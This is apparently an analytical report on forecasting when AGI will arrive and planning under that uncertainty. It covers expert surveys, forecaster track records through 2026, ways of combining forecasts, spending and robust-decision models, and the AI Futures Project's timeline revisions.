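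Despite both problems, a planner can still compare answers to the same question over time or between groups. But a planner who needs a date for a specific event should read the full question before using the median answer.

### Who answers

How a survey recruits respondents can matter as much as how it words its questions. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest ran a survey with almost the same definition of high-level machine intelligence as AI Impacts. It recruited its 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of the respondents expected such AI by 2030, twelve years earlier than the AI Impacts date. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two surveys summarised their answers, but people who follow a newsletter about AI forecasting are probably more likely to expect such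 AI soon.

Older surveys had the same weakness. Muehlhauser examined four of them in a 2013 essay for MIRI and concluded that enthusiasts were over-represented in all four. Three had questioned people at conferences on subjects such as machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median between 2040 and 2050 from another group of experts. That matches the latest AI Impacts result, but AI Impacts' own respondents gave 2061 in 2016, so the match doesn't show that opinion has been stable.

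AI Impacts avoids this problem by writing to everyone it can reach who published at the chosen venues, but its sample still has gaps. The organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less. These researchers have seen unreleased models, so including too few of them may make the median too late, though they also have a financial and professional stake in fast progress, which may bias their forecasts towards earlier dates. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, which would also make the median slightly too late.

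### Why experts get little practice

A careful sample of experts helps only if experts are good at the task. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on research into when expert judgement can be trusted. Experts do well at repetitive tasks that they can break into parts, especially if they quickly learn whether they were right, but badly at unique tasks with no feedback. Predicting when AGI will arrive is a unique task, and forecasters may not learn for decades whether they were right.

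How well people can predict AGI also depends on what is still needed to build it. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning steady work and spending, from insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a video game will take to develop, even though that is creative work, because they have seen many such projects finish. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. In the small Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough. If the majority is right, recent progress may be little help in predicting the date.

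Armstrong and Sotala also examined 95 published predictions of human-level AI. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. More than a third of the predictions (34) put it 16 to 25 years away, and 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years away is close enough to make the subject seem important, but too distant for the predictor to be likely to face awkward questions. The latest AI Impacts median was 18 years after the survey, which may still be right, but people have been predicting AI at about that distance for decades.

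The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently mistaken a column on how each person reached a prediction for one on who was an expert, and a few people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, ended up in both groups. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions, 54% of those by researchers working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The groups seem to differ, but there are too few predictions for firm conclusions. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about feedback, which didn't depend on the spreadsheet.

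Two older cases support that argument only in part. In a 1973 survey, researchers' most common estimate for AI with adult human intelligence was "more than 50 years". That was right if no such AI existed by 2023, but it would be just as right if AI took another thousand years. In 1989, 43 people at the world computer chess championship guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. One chose the correct year, 1997, and 29 guessed later or never. Chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades, and people who extended that trend came very close. The experts had good feedback on the trend but made too little use of it.

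### The record since 2025

Forecasters now have some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing, at least for short-range predictions. The AI Digest survey collected forecasts for the end of 2025, and in October 2026 Todd scored forecasts by LEAP's panellists, AI company leaders and himself.

| Quantity forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
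| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
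| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical panellist's forecasts were even further off than his. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did somewhat better but still underestimated it.

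The AI Digest respondents did much better on FrontierMath, though they had made their forecasts earlier. Their only large miss on a benchmark was Cybench, a test of hacking on which some of them thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, but models may have been as good at fixing software as they expected, with flaws in the test lowering the score. Epoch AI doubted this at the time, but OpenAI later found tests that rejected correct solutions in about 16% of the problems.

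#### Checking the time horizons

LEAP's figures mostly support Todd's claim that most people expected a time horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. But METR added the relevant result, 3 hours 6 minutes, on 8 May, and it exceeded only the public's median of 3 hours. It was slightly below the medians of the experts and superforecasters, though more than seven months of the forecast period remained. By November the 50% horizon was about a working week, so AI had probably passed the experts' and superforecasters' 80% figures as well.

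The other qualification is that superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on this question. Their median was slightly higher, and they expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while the experts expected it in 2030. Superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI more than experts had over the previous nine months. Todd's ranking may therefore describe superforecasters' past views of AI better than their current ones.

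The size of the error suggests that forecasters assumed the slower long-run trend would hold. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every seven months. That is close to METR's doubling time for the 50% horizon since 2019, but much slower than the 89 days METR had measured for the period since 2024. At the faster rate, the 80% horizon would reach almost 11 hours by the end of the year. Todd expected 6 hours, which implies doubling roughly every four months.

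He explains his earlier mistakes similarly. At the start of 2025, nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Progress then stayed on the fast trend.

#### Revenue and the wider economy

Revenue surprised people more than most benchmarks did. The AI Digest respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, yet their revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them a starting point of $4.7 billion when the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still too low.

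Forecasts of wider economic effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. Typical panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. These forecasts were easier to make, since economies rarely change much in eighteen months. Their accuracy doesn't show that anyone can predict when the large effects will begin.

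#### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

According to Todd, AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. He suggests that what they predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen months. That could mean a delay of up to a year, or that things take up to three times as long as predicted. The difference matters for longer forecasts. If a chief executive predicts AGI in two years, it would take two to three years with a delay of up to a year, but two to six if the error is a factor of up to three. Todd's rule comes from short-range predictions, which can't show which interpretation is right.

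The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which Todd cites, found that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event set in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen about three to ten months late. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

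This is a good result for a scenario that many people considered extreme. The scenario described the path its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so progress could be slower than the scenario and still faster than their median forecast. However, the team graded its own work, and the grades cover only the early part of the scenario. Its most disputed claim is that AI will greatly accelerate its own development, and a good match between the scenario and events before that point is only weak evidence for this claim.

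### An open problem in mathematics

The most striking possible miss is in mathematics. AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the typical estimate in 2023 was 27 years, or about 2050. In December 2024, it was about 2054, even though the same survey's date for high-level machine intelligence had moved earlier by five years.

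In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Nobody has verified the proof, and Todd says verification could take several years. If the proof is correct, AI solved the problem 28 years earlier than the surveyed researchers predicted, and less than two years after they answered. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

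LEAP's experts had been more optimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Helping to solve a problem is a lower standard than solving it unaided, so the two groups may have disagreed less than their dates suggest.

Even if reviewers find a fatal mistake in the proof, 2054 now looks much too late, given how quickly AI has improved at hard mathematics since the survey. But this doesn't show that the same researchers are equally wrong about AGI, because proving a theorem is a well-specified task, and most jobs also include work that is much less well specified.

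### What the record says about dating AGI

Counting misses before the year ends exaggerates the evidence that recent forecasts were too low. A forecast for the end of 2026 that is too low can be proven wrong as soon as the true figure passes it, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the end of the year. Anyone who scores these forecasts in October will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even if the forecasters are unbiased. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies may turn out too high, but he can't yet count it as a miss.

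The misses also share a cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and sets each forecast halfway between the results she would expect from each. If progress is fast, her forecasts for mathematics, programming, time horizons and revenue will probably all be too low, and all four misses will come from the same piece of bad luck.

Earlier forecasts show some of the same bias. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of a large tournament held in 2022, found that AI had improved faster on benchmarks than the participants expected. Open Philanthropy's analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money found that forecasters had also underestimated benchmark progress, but had overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Forecasters have underestimated benchmarks fairly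 persistently, while their errors on economic questions have gone in both directions. It is reasonable to expect the next benchmark forecast to be somewhat low, but eighteen months of surprises don't justify assuming that every forecast about AI will be too low.

Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks is also weak evidence of who is right about AGI. When Epoch AI compared AI Digest respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later, both groups had forecast 2025 about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks will improve slowly. Others expect it late despite expecting rapid improvement on benchmarks, because they doubt that it means much for real work, so a year of high scores gives them no reason to change their minds.

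The 2022 tournament will eventually provide a more direct test. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, that would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better, because they gave the outcome nine times as much probability. If he doesn't, the result will barely separate the two groups, because the experts gave that outcome 91% and the superforecasters 99%. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and forecasts of AGI itself will have this weakness until AGI arrives or many of the dates by which forecasters confidently expected it have passed.

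An organisation should therefore use forecasters' track records mainly to judge the forecasts that go into an AGI estimate. If a forecaster's estimate relies on rapid growth in time horizons, the accuracy of her past time-horizon forecasts is relevant evidence. But the assumption that a one-year horizon means AGI has not yet been tested.

### Combining forecasts that share their evidence

Muehlhauser's essay cites forecasting research finding that the average of a group's forecasts is often more accurate than the vast majority of the individual forecasts. But averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. All 421 AI Digest respondents saw the same outdated revenue figure, so adding more respondents who saw it would not have removed any error it caused.

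A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.6, the result is about 1.5. However many forecasts someone adds, the total can never exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*. If the errors of AI Impacts' 1,580 respondents had a correlation of only 0.2, the whole survey would be worth about five independent forecasters. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is unlikely to be close to zero among people who read the same papers and use the same models.

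The published forecasts also draw on shared evidence. The AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizons as an input, LEAP asks its panel about them, and Metaculus forecasters discuss them. Many forecasters also read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and think this consistency strengthens the evidence because the methods are independent. The methods differ, but they are much less independent than this suggests, because the people behind them all saw the same surprising AI models appear.

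An organisation can partly allow for overlap between forecasts, without estimating correlations, by grouping those that rest mainly on the same evidence and giving each group one share of the weight. Three models built on METR's trend would then together count about as much as one. A forecaster who uses different evidence, such as how long companies took to adopt earlier technologies, would get a full share, even if her method looked less sophisticated.

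The organisation should also average probabilities instead of dates. Suppose one group's median date for an event is 2028 and another's is 2050. The average is 2039, a year that perhaps neither group considers likely. If the first group gives the event an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2030 and the second gives it 10%, the equally weighted average is 45%. This keeps the early possibility visible and gives the chance that the event will come before a particular date.

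An average probability also includes the disagreement between forecasters, which an individual's range leaves out. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. If they measured variation as variance, the combined standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. An organisation that adopts one expert's range will therefore usually be too confident, even if it chooses a good expert.

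### A median that keeps moving

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier with each new survey. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The forecast time remaining fell from 45 years to 18, although only eight years had passed.

Part of the change may come from who answered, because AI Impacts expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six before the 2023 round, which produced the largest shift. The move from 2047 to 2042 is better evidence that opinion changed, because the organisers used the same six venues both times.

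Extrapolating the trend in survey estimates is a poor way to predict when AGI will arrive. The estimated time remaining fell by six years between the last two surveys and would reach zero in 2027 at that rate, but this trend tracks researchers' opinions. They revised their estimates because AI progress had surprised them, and if they expected to make further revisions in the same direction, they should have made them already. For example, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2042, but is confident that she will say 60% next year, already has a reason to say 60% now.

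Repeated moves in one direction suggest that forecasters have been reacting too slowly. With no other news, a median forecast should move slightly later as years pass without AGI. Researchers who moved theirs earlier three times must have kept seeing evidence they had not expected. The 2042 figure is also nearly two years old and predates most of the progress that Todd scored. If AI Impacts repeated the survey now, the date would probably be earlier again, and an organisation can allow for that.

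Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus' estimates of the time to AGI, including those that require robotics, had fallen from about 50 years to about five as of 2025, which implies a date around 2030. By July 2026, the median for the version with robotics was October 2032. The platform's forecasters can revise whenever they like, and after years of moving the date earlier, they seem to have moved it about two years later. This is a reason not to assume that the forecasts will keep moving earlier.

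## Turning an uncertain date into a plan

Combining several forecasts gives an organisation a probability distribution over the years in which AGI might arrive. Even when that distribution is right, the organisation can make the wrong choice if it takes the easiest approach and plans as if AGI will arrive in the median year.

### Why the median is a poor guide

In the running example, the slow plan is worth 100 if AGI is more than four years away and nothing if it comes sooner, while the quick plan is worth 40 either way. Suppose the median date is three and a half years away, and there is a 45% chance that AGI is more than four years away. Someone who plans for the median expects AGI within four years and chooses the quick plan, worth 40, even though the slow plan has an expected value of 45.

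The median misleads because it doesn't reflect how bad each mistake would be. Choosing the quick plan loses 60 if AGI comes late, and choosing the slow plan loses 40 if it comes early, so the slow plan can be better even when "early" is somewhat more likely. Planning for the median is reliable only when both mistakes are equally bad. One mistake was much worse than the other when Anthropic had to decide how much computing capacity to buy.

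Planning only for the most likely period has the same fault. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord divides an older forecast by Kokotajlo into US presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28% chance that AGI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. On these numbers, a campaigner who prepared only for the next term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

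### Planning for early and late dates

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He thinks a much narrower range is hard to justify, because anyone giving one would have to be almost certain that equally well-informed people were wrong.

Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town below can't ignore the risk just because experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord expects it to last until AI is already changing the world, when only crude responses will be left.

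He wants governments, universities and civil society to prepare more for early dates. People who already work on AI risk may have the opposite problem of betting on an early date instead of just insuring against one. He isn't sure, since it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

If AGI comes late, the world will also have changed by then. In 2028, the US president and the leading AI companies will probably be the same as now. By 2035, a crash may have wiped out some of those companies, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from regulators. Ord therefore advises people to consider approaches that would not work today, and to make fewer compromises to please whoever is currently in charge. They should also avoid claims that would discredit them if AGI took another decade.

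#### Advice for individuals

Many valuable projects, such as completing a doctorate or founding a research field, take five years or more to produce results. Ord estimates that a new book would take about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next best.

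This advice depends heavily on Ord's forecast. The estimates by Ryan Greenblatt that Coefficient Giving used in its career example give a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated by March 2031. If full automation made the book useless, a five-year project starting now would lose at least half its expected value, and would have to be more than twice as good as a project that had immediate benefits.

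Ord also draws on his own experience. He once worried that AGI would come too soon for his book *The Precipice* to matter, but he wrote it anyway and has since met many people who work on major risks because they read it. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity and now has more than 10,000 members. These cases show how much a slow project can achieve, but they are weak evidence about the odds that one will succeed before AGI arrives, because AGI did not come first for anyone who started in 2009.

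#### Dividing the work

A community can prepare for several possible AGI dates at once by dividing its work among projects of different lengths, and Ord wants that work to include more projects that need at least five years. Whether dividing the work is a good idea depends on how quickly the returns to each kind of project diminish.

Suppose a funder splits its money equally between the slow and quick plans. If half the money buys half the results, the split is worth 20 in the early case and 70 in the late case, and the single plan with the higher expected value is always at least as good. But funders usually pick the best projects first, so half the money may buy 70% of the results. The split is then worth 28 in the early case and 98 in the late case, and its expected value is higher than either plan's alone when the chance of the late case is between about 17% and 93%. An individual usually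 can't benefit from splitting in this way, because half a doctorate is worth much less than 70% of a whole one.

### A plan in stages

An organisation can also look for a plan that produces something soon and more later. Suppose it could offer a short course that trains research assistants, then let the best continue to full research training. Preparing the second stage takes some effort away from the first, so this staged plan is worth 35 if AGI comes early, slightly less than the quick plan. It is worth 80 if AGI comes late, because some people leave after the short course.

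| Chance of "late" | Quick plan | Staged plan | Slow plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 37 | 5 |
| 20% | 40 | 44 | 20 |
| 40% | 40 | 53 | 40 |
| 60% | 40 | 62 | 60 |
| 80% | 40 | 71 | 80 |
| 95% | 40 | 78 | 95 |

If *p* is the chance of "late", the staged plan is worth 35 + 45*p*. It is the best of the three plans when *p* is between about 11% and 64%. Forecasters who put *p* at 15% and 60% would disagree about the original two plans, but they can both recommend this one.

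The staged plan is most advantageous at 40%, the old break-even point, where it is worth 13 more than either alternative. An organisation that can't tell which side of a break-even point it is on may therefore gain more from looking for a third option than from improving its forecast.

Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply a chance of "late" above 80%, which makes the slow plan better than the staged one. But at 80%, the staged plan loses only 9, compared with 40 for the quick plan, so it would be a reasonable compromise for an organisation whose members can't agree.

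### When no staged plan is good enough

A staged plan that compromises between the slow and quick plans is worth considering only if its expected value is more than 40 when the chance of "late" is 40%. A plan worth 15 in the early case and 55 in the late case has an expected value of 31 at that point, so it would not be the best choice at any probability.

Other options can't be divided into useful stages. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives examples of work that suits particular dates. Recruiting school pupils to the field, or supporting candidates for junior political office who may later rise to senior posts, is much more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if full automation happens soon.

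An organisation in this position has to judge which side of the break-even point it is on and whether its efforts would achieve more if AGI arrives early than if it arrives late.

### Whether early dates deserve extra weight

Some AI safety researchers think most people in the field should concentrate on early dates, even though late ones are also quite likely. Effort is scarce now and the near future is easier to plan for, as Coefficient Giving's essay also argued. Early arrival may be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. These researchers also expect work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AGI comes late, and think the reverse is less often true.

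Critics doubt that acting on early forecasts does little harm if AGI turns out to be far off. They say some AI companies have used the prospect of early AGI to justify building it themselves, which speeds up its development.

Forethought gives a more general reply. An extra year before AGI allows people to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. It also points out that preventing an AI takeover achieves more if the future that follows is a good one. The benefit of work against takeover is therefore

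reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

Two Forethought researchers separately estimated the second factor for three dates at which AI research might become fully automated. Each multiplied together the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as a tiny group seizing control of the world or a war that wrecks civilisation. On their scale, 1 means that a future close to the best possible is certain.

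| AI research fully automated by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both preferred 2035. They thought very early dates made it easier for a few people to seize power, while very late dates gave authoritarian countries, especially China, more influence. By their figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case. These figures don't allow for how likely each case is. If 2035 were twice as likely as 2027, the equivalent cut in the 2027 case would be 2.6 or 3.1 points.

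Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well achieve that much more in the early case. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. Forethought tentatively recommends that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-assisted coups, focus on dates around 2045.

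The numbers are very weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledged that estimating on another day could easily have put the short timeline ahead. The division by type of work is more convincing, and it shows that the dispute is narrower than it first appears. Ord agrees that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and his main complaint is that people pass over projects that need five years or more. A skilled engineer and a large foundation could reasonably accept the same forecast and prepare for different dates.

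### Models of spending before an unknown deadline

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put the case for early dates into a simple formula. He compared a small amount of extra work that would help if AGI came by about 2035 with work that would help if it came in the following fifty years. Since nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, he assumed that each doubling of total effort would add about the same chance of solving it. An extra hour of work therefore matters less when other people will do more:

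value of early-date work ÷ value of late-date work = *P* × *U* × *W*.

*P* is how likely AGI is to come in the early period compared with the late one, *U* is how useful today's work would be in the early case compared with the late one, and *W* is the total work people will have done if AGI comes late, divided by the total if it comes early. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work aimed at an early date was about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one, even though AGI was much less likely to come early.

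A second model assumed that work on a problem attracts more people to it. A contribution to late-date work then has longer to grow, so the model favoured such work by about 1.5 to 1. Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

The first result depends heavily on *W*, for which individual estimates ranged from 1.4 to 30. Using 1.4 with the median estimates for the other variables gives 0.46, which favours late-date work. *P* has also changed since 2015. If the two periods are now equally likely and nothing else has changed, the first model favours early-date work by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. But far more people now work on AI safety, so the other estimates need updating too.

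#### How fast a funder should spend

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked how quickly a funder should spend its money. In their model, a single funder starts with $4 billion. Each year it can buy safety research, buy influence over AI developers, or save its money and earn a return. Spending more in a single year brings diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget produces only about 23% more new research. Influence loses half its value in less than three years.

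Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation does little at first, then a great deal, then little again. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it chooses the spending plan that maximises

Σ P(AGI arrives in year *t*) × P(success given preparedness in year *t*) × discount for year *t*.

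The discount allows for other disasters that might make the work useless before AGI arrives. This table shows the funder's best average annual spending between 2022 and 2030, as a share of its money.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. Funders should spend faster if timelines are shorter, however hard the problem is, but the effect of difficulty depends on when AGI arrives. If the problem is hard, a funder should spend quickly when AGI is near, because it will have no other chance, and save when AGI is distant, until it can afford enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve.

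The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". The model largely leaves out safety research that other people pay for, and it assumes that the funder's spending can't delay AGI. The estimate of available money also included the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after the model appeared.

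Cook then ran the model with nearly all the inputs uncertain, including the return on savings, which meant the funder could lose money. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan that changed the rate once was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results came from a small number of simulations, but they are more useful to a funder that doesn't trust any particular set of inputs. They still supported spending faster than funders did at the time.

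Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate how much a better forecast would help a funder weighing two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and the other 2039. If the funder was almost certain of the wrong one, switching to the right one and changing its spending improved its results by roughly 20–40%. Changing its confidence in either forecast by less than ten percentage points brought almost no benefit. By this estimate, avoiding false certainty matters much more to a funder than deciding whether a forecast deserves 45% or 50% confidence.

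### Robust decision-making

These models all require a probability for each date. Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision-making for cases where people can't agree on those probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls this "deep uncertainty", where the parties may not know or agree on how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or which outcomes they prefer. AGI timelines involve all three kinds of disagreement.

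In robust decision making, planners first list possible actions, uncertainties outside anyone's control, and standards for judging the results. A computer then calculates how each plan would perform in hundreds or even millions of possible futures. The planners look for a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of those futures, search for the futures in which it does badly, and try to improve it. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computing power is used to test plans rather than to make better predictions.

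One way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan would have achieved there. The running example has only two futures:

| Plan | Regret if AGI comes early | Regret if AGI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Slow | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Staged | 5 | 20 | 20 |

The staged plan has the smallest worst-case regret, and finding this out required no probabilities.

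Robust plans often change as people learn more. Lempert and colleagues tried their method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, and found that no strategy fixed in advance was robust. A strategy with a "safety valve" gave better results. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a safety valve for climate policy that ensures emissions fall but keeps the cost from rising too high. An AI developer could similarly commit to stronger security at a fixed date, but limit how much the added security would slow its research. The rules for changing a plan need as much care as the plan itself.

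RAND's more recent advice on AGI follows the same approach. Sarma and colleagues want governments to be flexible enough to pursue different goals as circumstances change, adaptive enough to respond to unexpected developments, and robust enough to withstand shocks. They consider the first two especially important because AI may advance faster than a fixed programme can handle. They also recommend separating policies that are useful whenever AGI arrives from those that assume a particular arrival date, such as strict safety rules that take effect soon.

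#### What robustness costs

The staged plan is robust, but it is not the best plan in either future. If good evidence puts the chance of "late" at 95%, choosing the staged plan gives up 17 units of expected value to protect against a small risk. That is a large sacrifice for an organisation that makes many such choices and can survive losing a few.

The method also depends on which futures the planners include. Leaving out the late case reduces the quick plan's regret to zero, and leaving out the early case does the same for the slow plan.

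Adding an unlikely future can change the result just as much. Suppose a supporter of the slow plan proposes a third case, in which AGI comes late and the graduates do far better than anyone expected. In that case, the slow plan would be worth 300, the staged plan 200 and the quick plan 40. The staged plan's largest regret rises to 100, while the slow plan's stays at 40, so a planner minimising the largest regret would switch to the slow plan.

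But if the new case has a 1% chance, the ordinary late case 30% and the early case 69%, the slow plan has an expected value of 33, compared with 50 for the staged plan. To reject the enthusiast's argument, the planners have to forecast that the new case is too unlikely to change which plan is better.

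## Revising the estimate when new evidence arrives

A plan that depends on a probability may have to change when the probability does. The AI Futures Project is a good case study because its forecasters publish their revisions and their reasons for them. In the nineteen months after *AI 2027* appeared, they moved their dates later once and earlier three times.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

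| Published | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | The scenario puts the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, in 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes about 3–5 years later than in the previous model | AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding |
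| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Time horizons were growing faster, and Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo says November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and corrections to the model |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been about 2030. | METR's report on Anthropic |

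The milestones change from row to row, so only the April and August dates are directly comparable. Even that comparison has a caveat, because the team clarified in August that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible.

The December revision looked larger than it was. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. The team left the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. According to Longterm Wiki, the team later complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had compared this most likely year with a new median. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its median falls after its most likely year, so the comparison would have shown a delay even if nobody had changed their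 mind.

Secondhand accounts can also leave out the main reason for a revision. 一色, who edits a section of a Japanese technology site, gives the December model's central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. He attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. The AI Futures Project mainly cited its lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research. Someone who relied on the Japanese account would have tracked the shortages and might have missed the evidence about research speed that changed the forecast in November.

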